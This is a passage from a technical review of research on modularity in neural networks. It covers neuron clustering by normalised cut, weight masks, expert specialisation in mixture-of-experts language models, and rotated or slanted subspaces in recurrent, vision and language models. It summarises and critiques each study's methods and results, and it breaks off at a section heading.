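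Limiting activity instead of connections can also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense but let at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of their model's five layers be active at a time. In tests on 15 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Each circuit explained a single prompt, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

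### Networks without the added cost

All these experiments changed the training or the selection, so they show that a pressure can produce modules or small circuits, but not that ordinary training contains such a pressure. The comparison networks, which were trained or evolved without the added pressure, are more informative about ordinary training, and they mostly lacked modules or small circuits. None of the retina runs that selected for performance alone separated left from right, and dense transformers needed much larger circuits than sparse ones.

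Ordinary training often includes a mild penalty on weights, but usually on their squares. In the two-input example, that penalty favours mixing. Larger networks with several layers may behave differently, so the example doesn't show that the usual penalty works against modules everywhere.

Dense networks may also have more structure than these comparisons suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits in ordinary language models using the models' own neurons. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The neurons gave equally sparse circuits, so extra pressure toward sparsity may not be necessary for finding sparse circuits. This result does not settle whether different tasks use separate circuits.

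It is also possible that dense models contain the same mechanisms as sparse ones in a compressed form, with many features sharing neurons through superposition. Gao and colleagues ran a first test of this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between the two at every layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. But Gao and colleagues had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so its parts could usefully translate the dense model's computation without corresponding to parts that ordinary training had produced.

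## Trained networks divided into groups of neurons and weights

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups searched ordinary trained networks for modules made up of neurons or single weights, the most obvious units. Most of their networks were small image classifiers, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models.

### Clusters of neurons

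*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. The method uses only the weights, not the neurons' activity when the network processes an image. The same group introduced the method in an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

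To judge a division of the neurons into $k$ groups, they used the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all link ends in the group. In the example of two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has seven link ends and one link that leaves it, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Moving the node at one end of the joining link into the other group raises the normalised cut to 0.7. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's link strength that leaves it, which is 14% for the two triangles.

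The researchers have to fix the number of groups in advance, because putting every neuron in one group would give a perfect score of zero. The 2020 paper mostly used 4 groups and the 2021 paper used 12, so their scores are not directly comparable.

No known method can find the best division of a large network in a reasonable time, so both papers used an approximation called *spectral clustering*. It starts from the matrix $D^{-1}(D - A)$, where $A$ contains the link strengths and $D$ contains each neuron's total link strength. The algorithm finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. Each list has one number per neuron. Strongly linked neurons tend to have similar numbers in the lists that the matrix shrinks most. For the two triangles, the first list has the same number for every neuron. The second has 1, 1 and 0.59 for one triangle and −0.59,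 −1 and −1 for the other, so the sign separates them. To form 12 groups, the algorithm uses 12 lists as coordinates and groups the neurons that lie close together.

As a baseline, the researchers clustered copies of each trained network in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the weights' values but not their arrangement. In the 2020 paper, they compared each network with 320 shuffled copies.

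Those networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the researchers *pruned* them, gradually removing 90% of the weights while training continued. They also trained some networks with *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron.

| Images | Dropout | Normalised cut | Average of shuffled copies | Networks more clustered than all their copies |
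|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, five were *less* clustered than all their shuffled copies. These networks classified only about 42% of new photographs correctly, so they may have learned too little to have much structure. But the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of those ten were more clustered than all their copies.

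Even the positive results are small. In the digit networks without dropout, about half of a typical group's link strength went to neurons outside the group, and shuffling the weights barely changed that share. The 2020 paper describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Pruning, dropout and other architectures

The 2021 experiments separated the effects of pruning and dropout. In digit networks with 12 groups, the share of link strength that left a typical group was as follows.

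| Training | Trained network | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 85% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Dropout, then pruned | 70% | 77% |

Training alone made all five networks more clustered than their 50 shuffled copies, but only by about one percentage point. Pruning increased clustering more, but most of that increase also appeared in the shuffled copies and therefore came from having fewer connections. Dropout increased the difference between the trained networks and their copies.

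A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not help. After pruning, digit networks trained with it had a normalised cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies. A penalty on squared weights sometimes produced scores near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues considered these scores misleading and retrained the networks until none had nearly disconnected neurons, so the published averages for that penalty exclude those cases.

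The results also varied with the type of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image. After pruning, no small convolutional network was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and pruning was clearly more clustered, scoring 6.34 against 7.98 for its copies. Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All six were more clustered than at least 99% of their copies, but the differences were often tiny. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13 against 4.19.

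### What the clusters reflect

To test whether gradient descent clusters weights whatever it is learning, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and did not become more clustered before pruning. With only 3,000, the networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and after pruning, all ten were more clustered than their copies. Clustering therefore accompanies learning, but a cluster does not have to correspond to a meaningful part of a task, because random labels have no subtasks.

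Filan and colleagues also built a task with two natural parts. The network was given two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum. It could process each digit separately before combining the results. In the control, both digits were always the same, and the network only had to output that digit. After pruning, the adding networks scored 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their copies. The control networks scored 8.92, compared with 9.04. This supports the idea that separable tasks produce clusters, but with images of clothing the difference between the two tasks was much smaller. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were more clustered than those trained on digits alone, but less clustered than those trained on lines alone. Filan and colleagues would have expected the mixture to produce more clustering than either kind of picture alone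 if separate neurons had specialised in each kind.

The starting weights affected clustering more than any of these tasks did. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights by 0.6, then trained and pruned the networks as usual. The final normalised cut for digits was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without tags, and accuracy was almost the same (98.3% against 98.4%). So a much more clustered network can do this task about equally well, but training from the usual random weights doesn't produce one. The same method had little effect on convolutional networks.

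None of these scores shows what a group does. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also included an ablation test on a clothing network with ten groups. The researchers disabled each group's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of random neurons. Some groups mattered significantly more than random sets. But the test measured overall accuracy, not which abilities were lost, and the researchers acknowledge that it gives "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

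### Grouping neurons by causes or effects

Another approach was to group neurons by how they behave. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, did this for 249 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in eight ways. Four of the measures were "upstream" and compared what drives the neurons. One, for example, was based on whether two activations rise and fall together from image to image. The other four were "downstream" and compared the neurons' effects, such as how the network's outputs would change if each activation changed slightly. For each measure, Lange and colleagues then searched for the grouping with the highest Newman's $Q$.

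The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, as did the downstream measures, but there was little overlap between the upstream and downstream groupings. For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the network's score for 8 and the other its score for 9. Upstream measures would group these neurons together, but downstream measures, which compare what neurons affect, would not.

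Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly. Researchers searching for modules therefore have to specify which kind of similarity they are using, and their choice can determine the result. However, all the networks learned only to recognise digits, and Lange and colleagues note that this task may not have a meaningful modular solution.

They had expected dropout to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised $Q$ more than any other change they tried. The number of groups hardly changed. They proposed that $Q$ rose because the neurons in each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout silenced. This may also explain why dropout made Filan's networks more clustered. If so, those clusters are partly sets of backup neurons, which is not what people usually mean by modules.

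### Masks that find the weights for a task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules made up of individual weights. They argued that neurons are like wires, because two tasks can use the same neuron but different weights.

They first trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. They then chose a subtask and gave each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$, equal to 1 or 0, so that the network used $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$. The set of switches is called a *mask*. Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch directly, because a switch has no in-between values. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each switch an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability that the switch is on:

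$$P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}$$

During mask training, the program samples the switches at random and uses a smooth approximation to work out how each $l_i$ should change. The loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second term pushes the switches towards off. Every weight starts with a 90% chance of staying, and the weights that finish above 50% form the module for the subtask.

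Csordás and colleagues looked for *specialisation*, where a network uses different weights for different operations, and *reuse*, where it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same operation. A programmer would normally want both, writing one routine for addition and calling it wherever a program needs to add.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. In a simple feedforward network, whose signals pass through the layers once, the addition mask usually made the network add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, tended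 to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

The test of reuse gave the opposite result. A network had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could use the same weights for both. They then found the weights for each sum and removed them.

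| Weights removed | Accuracy on $a + b$ | Accuracy on $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for $a + b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Those for $c + d$ | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two separate parts. Recurrent networks did the same, with an even cleaner separation. Both parts perform the same operation, so a double dissociation like this one can show that two parts are separate without showing that they perform different operations.

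In these experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary networks cannot easily move information without changing it. A shared adder would have to receive both pairs of numbers in the same form, but the weights that carry the numbers to it also transform them.

They also found little reuse in a harder test, in which a network learned to recognise digits under a series of different pixel scramblings. The network could have relearned its first layer each time to undo the scrambling and kept the later layers, but it mostly used new weights in the later layers until it ran out of unused ones.

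Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also had weights that mattered mainly for one class. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights specific to airplanes, the network began to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

Drori warns that pruned circuits may not work the way the full network does, and this warning also applies to masks. The removal tests are more convincing because they show what the network can't do without those weights.

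### Splitting a classifier without changing its decisions

A recent successor to this work, *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026), uses similar masks but sets explicit conditions for success. It examines when a classifier can be split into smaller parts without changing its *decision boundaries*, the places where a tiny change in the input changes the predicted class. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary examples and still behave differently near these boundaries.

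Lee and colleagues made one part for each class by learning which neurons or channels that part could do without. The combined classifier chooses the class whose part gives the highest score. If $S_i$ is the set of units that part $i$ uses and $S$ is the set of all units, a network passes their test when

$$\text{disagreement} \le 0.1, \qquad \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le 0.5, \qquad \frac{|S_i|}{|S|} \le 0.7$$

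The disagreement is the share of difficult inputs on which the combined parts and the original network choose different classes. Difficult inputs are the 20% of inputs for which the original network's top two scores are closest. The second condition limits how much any two parts overlap, and the third requires each part to be at least 30% smaller than the original.

A meaningful split must meet both of the last two conditions. One pruning method kept the disagreement to 1%, but its parts overlapped by 99%, so it had essentially found the same smaller network for every class.

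The only combination of model and task that passed was a small version of BERT, an early transformer language model, trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its disagreement was 5%, and its largest overlap was 0.36. The same kind of model failed on news stories in four categories, with a disagreement of 21%. A convolutional network and an image transformer both failed on CIFAR-10. According to the abstract, language transformers largely preserve their boundaries when split, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

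The success is also weaker evidence of separate parts than it seems. Each part kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters, for an overlap of 0.33, which is close to the largest overlap Lee and colleagues found. Their result shows that different halves of the network can each recognise a class well enough for the combined classifier to work, but not that the original network handled the classes in separate places.

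### Specialised neurons in language models

Large language models offer far more tasks to compare. The easiest way to look for specialised neurons is to measure which are most active on a given kind of text, but a neuron can be active without being needed. *CRANE* (2026) therefore chooses neurons by how much they contribute to a language and tests them by intervention. It finds neurons that matter disproportionately for particular languages but also take part in processing others.

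Ablation gives stronger evidence if researchers also check the other functions. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of its next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. These neurons clearly matter for grammar, but that comparison alone doesn't show whether the model could still do arithmetic without them.

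The broadest test so far comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a separate network in the human brain. For every task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored each neuron:

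$$\text{score}_i = (z_i - z_i') \times \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and the last factor measures how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on that neuron. The top 0.1% of neurons count as the ones the model uses for the task.

Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains fairly well. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the other version of the problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

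| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary within a domain doesn't seem to fully explain the separation between domains. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Training did not penalise the six models for each active neuron, so this kind of specialisation doesn't seem to require pressure to save energy like the brain's.

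But the scoring method makes models look more modular than they are. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model depends on it, so the method tends to miss neurons that many tasks share. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) found such common neurons with a different method, and the remaining neurons mainly affected their own tasks only after the common ones were set aside. Even within a domain, two tasks usually have mostly different top neurons, with an overlap of 12.9%, so the four domains are loose groups of tasks rather than four fixed sets of neurons.

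### Languages and school subjects

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and got a different result when they divided text by academic subject. They compared four groups of subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, and separately compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they added up its average activity in each of the four categories, and they called the neuron selective if more than 60% of that total came from one category. A neuron equally active in all four categories would get 25% of its total from each.

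None of the 939,008 neurons was selective for a subject, but for languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% were. Armstrong and colleagues then disabled the 2% of neurons that most favoured each category. With the Chinese neurons disabled, the largest model assigned each piece of Chinese text a probability about 5,000 times lower on average than it did with random neurons disabled. Its predictions of English text barely changed. The sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped. Disabling the code neurons also impaired mathematics, cutting accuracy on English word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling random neurons did.

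Although no neuron was selective for a subject, a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. The information is therefore spread over many neurons, as it would be if the modules were rotated off the neuron axes. Ablation also gave some evidence of specialization by subject, since disabling the neurons that most favoured a subject damaged performance on that subject up to 2.4 times as much as on the others.

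Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate sets of neurons form only where the training data already divide at the level of individual words and symbols. Chinese and English text share few tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, whereas biology and physics textbooks share many. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it by training models on different data. It also fits poorly with the results of Han and colleagues, whose physical and social reasoning problems were both in ordinary English. Han and colleagues used larger models and chose neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their average activity. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

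### Experts chosen by a router

Some language models are designed with separate groups of neurons and weights. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers contain many small networks called experts, and a component called the router saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. Engineers choose the number of experts, but what each one does is learned during training.

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in topics. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that they mostly don't, and describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. Other studies found experts that the router picked more often for particular subjects. According to Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, both sides had counted how often the router picked each expert on texts labelled by topic. These labels are crude, because a mathematics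 problem may contain a long story about trains, and every word of it would count as mathematics. The counts also leave out how much an expert contributes once the router has picked it.

An expert that handles few tokens can also look specialised by chance. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) corrects for this by calculating how specialised each expert would seem if it had received the same number of tokens at random.

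Zhuo and colleagues changed the units to the features of sparse autoencoders, which they trained on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the activity of a feature divides exactly among them:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j \,(w_i \cdot u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is the weight the router gives it, $w_i$ is the direction the feature reads, and $b_i$ is a constant.

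In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the router gave its top expert a weight of only 23%. Zhuo and colleagues counted an expert as dominant for a feature if its average share was at least 20%. By that standard, 62% of the layer's features had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts dominated almost entirely different features. According to a language model's descriptions of the features, one expert mainly handled Java and Android code, another handled web pages, and a third handled geography and weather. Experts that shared features usually handled related subjects.

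This is good evidence that experts specialise more finely than labels such as "code" can show. But an expert can contribute to a feature without being necessary for a task, so the result does not replace an ablation test. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that each expert contains neurons for several domains. The router still sends between 4 and 26 percentage points more of a domain's text than of other text to experts with a disproportionate share of that domain's neurons. The boundaries engineers set between experts therefore only partly match the division of work.

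## Recurrent networks trained on several tasks

Whether a network's modules show up as groups of neurons can depend on the function that each neuron applies to its input. The evidence comes from recurrent networks, whose feedback lets them retain information about earlier inputs. In 2019 the neuroscientist Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks of 256 neurons, each on the same 20 tasks, most of them taken from animal experiments. A network received one or more directions as input and, in most tasks, had to respond with a direction. In the Anti task, it had to respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. In DM1, two stimuli appeared together, and it had to respond towards the stronger one. Other tasks added a delay between stimulus and response. An extra input indicated which task to perform, and training mixed all the tasks.

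Yang and colleagues measured which neurons took part in which task by calculating each neuron's *task variance*, or how much its activity varies across stimuli within a task. Neurons with similar profiles across the 20 tasks fell into about a dozen clusters. Disabling one cluster mainly harmed performance on the Anti tasks, and disabling another mainly harmed decisions between stimuli. Tasks that needed the same step often shared a cluster, so the clusters were functional modules for steps rather than whole tasks.

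For any two tasks, A and B, a single number shows which task a neuron favours:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\text{Var}_A - \text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B}$$

This fractional task variance is 1 for a neuron whose activity varies only in task A and −1 for one whose activity varies only in task B. For Anti and DM1, most neurons had values near 1 or −1.

Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with different combinations of settings, and the neurons' activation function affected the clusters most. *Softplus*, $\ln(1+e^x)$, always gives a positive number and has no upper limit. *Tanh* gives a number between −1 and 1. Of the networks that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with softplus, or with the simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the lowest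 number the method could give. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suggested studying networks without clusters by looking at the activity of all the neurons together.

### Steps that several tasks share

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, did this for 15 of the tasks. They looked for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A network that has to remember a direction, for example, develops a ring of fixed points. The stimulus moves the activity towards one place on the ring, where the activity stays after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues call a set of fixed points and the movement around it a *dynamical motif*.

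To test whether two tasks used the same motif, they gradually changed the task input from one task to the other and tracked the fixed points. Between two memory tasks, the ring shifted smoothly and never disappeared, so the tasks shared it. Between a delayed Anti task and a task requiring an immediate response toward the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped. This method gives stronger evidence that tasks share a motif than that they don't, because another path between the two inputs might have avoided the jump.

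Networks shared motifs even when they were large and had no noise, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found that their networks learned addition twice. The difference may be because each of Csordás's two sums had its own inputs and outputs, while Driscoll's tasks all used the same ones.

In softplus networks, clusters of neurons carried out the motifs. When Driscoll and colleagues disabled one cluster, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The networks could also reuse motifs in new tasks. After learning a delayed Anti task and a memory task, one network quickly learned to remember a stimulus and respond in the opposite direction, even though training adjusted only the weights from the new task's input. Networks that had never learned an Anti task took much longer or failed. *Building compositional tasks with shared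 neural subspaces* studies the same question in the brains of two monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks.

The tanh networks showed similar relationships between the stages of different tasks, but these did not appear in individual neurons. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that these networks also had clusters, "simply not aligned to unit axes". They based this on which stages had similar patterns of variance and did not test it by ablation.

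*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) suggests that Kashtan and Alon's experiments with changing goals may explain why training on many tasks produces clusters. But in Yang's networks the task input identified the current task, so the weights never had to change when the task did. And the tanh networks learned the same tasks without forming clusters of neurons, so the choice of tasks cannot fully explain the clusters.

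### Reordering, rotating and slanting the axes

Saha and colleagues used ablation to test whether tanh networks have modules that are not aligned with neurons. At any moment, the activity of a 256-neuron network is a list of 256 numbers, $h$. They searched for a matrix $Q$ that turns this list into another of the same length, divided into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

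The first two blocks should carry what tasks A and B need, and the residual block $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. The search has three levels, each allowing a wider range of matrices $Q$. At the unit level, $Q$ can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ can also rotate the axes, which stay at right angles. At the linear level, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions far more than others, so the new axes need not be at right angles.

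Slanted axes, which need not be perpendicular, can separate functions that rotated perpendicular axes cannot. Suppose a network stores one quantity along one direction and a second quantity along another, 60 degrees away. Removing all activity along the first direction also removes part of the second quantity. If the axes follow the two directions, one can set the first quantity to zero without changing the second.

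In principle, this works however close together the two directions are, so the limit on stretching matters. Saha and colleagues limit the *condition number*, the largest factor by which $Q$ stretches any direction divided by the smallest. The condition number is 1.7 for two directions 60 degrees apart and about 115 for two directions one degree apart.

To train $Q$, they kept the network's own weights fixed and recorded its activity on both tasks. They then adjusted $Q$ together with two simple linear readouts, one for each task's block, to minimise

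$$\text{loss} = E_A + E_B + \lambda R$$

Here $E_A$ is the error on task A when its readout sees only $z_A$, $E_B$ is the same for task B and $z_B$, and the last term keeps $Q$ within the chosen level. This loss requires each block to contain enough information for its own task, but it does not require the other block to lack that information. The ablation tests whether the network needs the block. At every time step, Saha and colleagues transformed the activity with $Q$, set one block to zero, transformed the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task and calculated a double dissociation index:

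$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the drops on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller of $s_A$ and $s_B$ exceeds the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$.

One set of experiments used a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues designed to study decisions. A tanh network receives noisy motion and noisy colour signals together, with a cue indicating which one to judge. With slanted axes, the average accuracies of ten networks were as follows.

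| Block removed | Motion decisions | Colour decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37. Reordering or rotating the axes gave an index close to zero for every block size tested. The networks also depended on the residual outside the two blocks, since removing it harmed both kinds of decision about equally.

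Networks can also hold information they don't need. For each network, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and another that best predicted the colour. The two directions were almost at right angles and gave good predictions, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers had to remove blocks of about 15 dimensions to get the full effect.

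### Hidden modules in tanh networks

For the main test, Saha and colleagues trained new versions of the networks that Yang and colleagues had described, using 11 of the tasks. All reached more than 95% accuracy. For a given pair of tasks, they counted a neuron as specialised if its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. For Anti and DM1, 74% of neurons in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks were specialised. The dissociation indices for the same two tasks were as follows:

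| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Slanted axes | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who tested only sets of neurons would conclude that the tanh networks had almost no modules for these tasks. A double dissociation appears only after rotation, and it provides causal evidence for Driscoll's conclusion.

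However, the tanh networks still look less modular than the softplus ones at every level. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be correct about 20% of the time. If each ablation reduced its own task to guessing and left the other intact, the index would be between about 0.75 and 0.8. Only the softplus networks come close to that. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so it may have missed a better map, but these results don't show that tanh networks are as modular as softplus networks on the right axes.

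### Whether the search created the modules

The two tasks to separate are specified before the search begins, and a flexible enough search might find structure in any network, so the strength of the result depends on the controls.

The linear search does not separate every pair of tasks. Some pairs should be inseparable because they share their main computation, such as DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli, or DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore irrelevant stimuli. On these pairs, the search scored at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, even with the most favourable block size and stretching limit.

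Two further controls used the ten networks trained on motion and colour. For each network, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same factors as the learned map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in this comparison. They also repeated the search five times per network after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an average index of 0.010. In every network, the learned map scored higher than all the random maps and shuffled searches. A flexible map is therefore not enough to produce a high index, and the activity must also have a real relationship to the task.

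But Saha and colleagues did not run these two controls on the tanh networks trained on 11 tasks, which gave rise to the best-known claim of missing modules. The only control for those networks is the inseparable pairs, which differ from Anti and DM1 in more than modularity. Anti and DM1 have different stimuli and task inputs, which could push the activity in different directions even in a network that had learned no separate parts. One could test this by giving a network fixed random recurrent weights, training only its outputs on the two tasks, and running the same search. If that network also scored near 0.4, training would not explain the separation.

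The choice of the final map also favoured dissociation. Every 100 rounds, Saha and colleagues used recorded activity to estimate how selectively the blocks affected the two tasks, and they kept the map with the best estimate. The final score came from new trials and from ablations in the running network, so it is a fair test of the chosen map. Still, the procedure selected maps for dissociation as well as task information. A shuffled search with the same selection would control for this in the 11-task networks too.

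### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in trained vision and language models. For vision, they repainted each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained $Q$ so that images of the same scene had similar activity in a content block, and images in the same style had similar activity in a style block.

They tested the blocks on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found the 99 others with the most similar activity in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, when the axes could be slanted, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did, and neighbours in the content block shared its content 5.3 times as often as those in the style block. With rotation, the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with reordering they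 were 1.1 and 1.0, close to no separation. Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family of convolutional networks had hardly any separation at any level.

For language, one block had to group sentences with the same meaning, and the other had to group those with the same grammatical structure. The score is 0 if both blocks are equally good at finding a matching sentence, and 1 if only the intended block finds it. The results for the closest match in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, were as follows.

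| Transformation | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Slanted axes | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The results for meaning are less surprising because paraphrases often share words. Shared words are less likely to explain the grammar results, because sentences with the same structure shared few words in the same positions.

Two control tests in vision support the method. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of digit images from the digits' categories, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. The search failed to separate them, but it could still separate content from style in the same images.

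These vision and language experiments measured retrieval, although the abstract describes their results as dissociations "under subspace ablation". Saha and colleagues did not remove the content block and check whether a vision model could still recognise textures, or remove the grammar block and check what a language model wrote. They name such tests as a next step. The tests matter because the motion and colour experiments had already shown that a direction can carry information the network does not need. The retrieval results show that information about style and content is separable, but not that the models process style and content separately.

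When Saha and colleagues varied the block sizes in Swin-Base, some of the maps allowed at the linear level had condition numbers around 10,000. With only two axes, that would put the axes about a hundredth of a degree apart, and it would be hard to regard them as separate parts. Most maps were far less extreme, and the blocks were also separable at much lower condition numbers.

### Why modules line up with neurons

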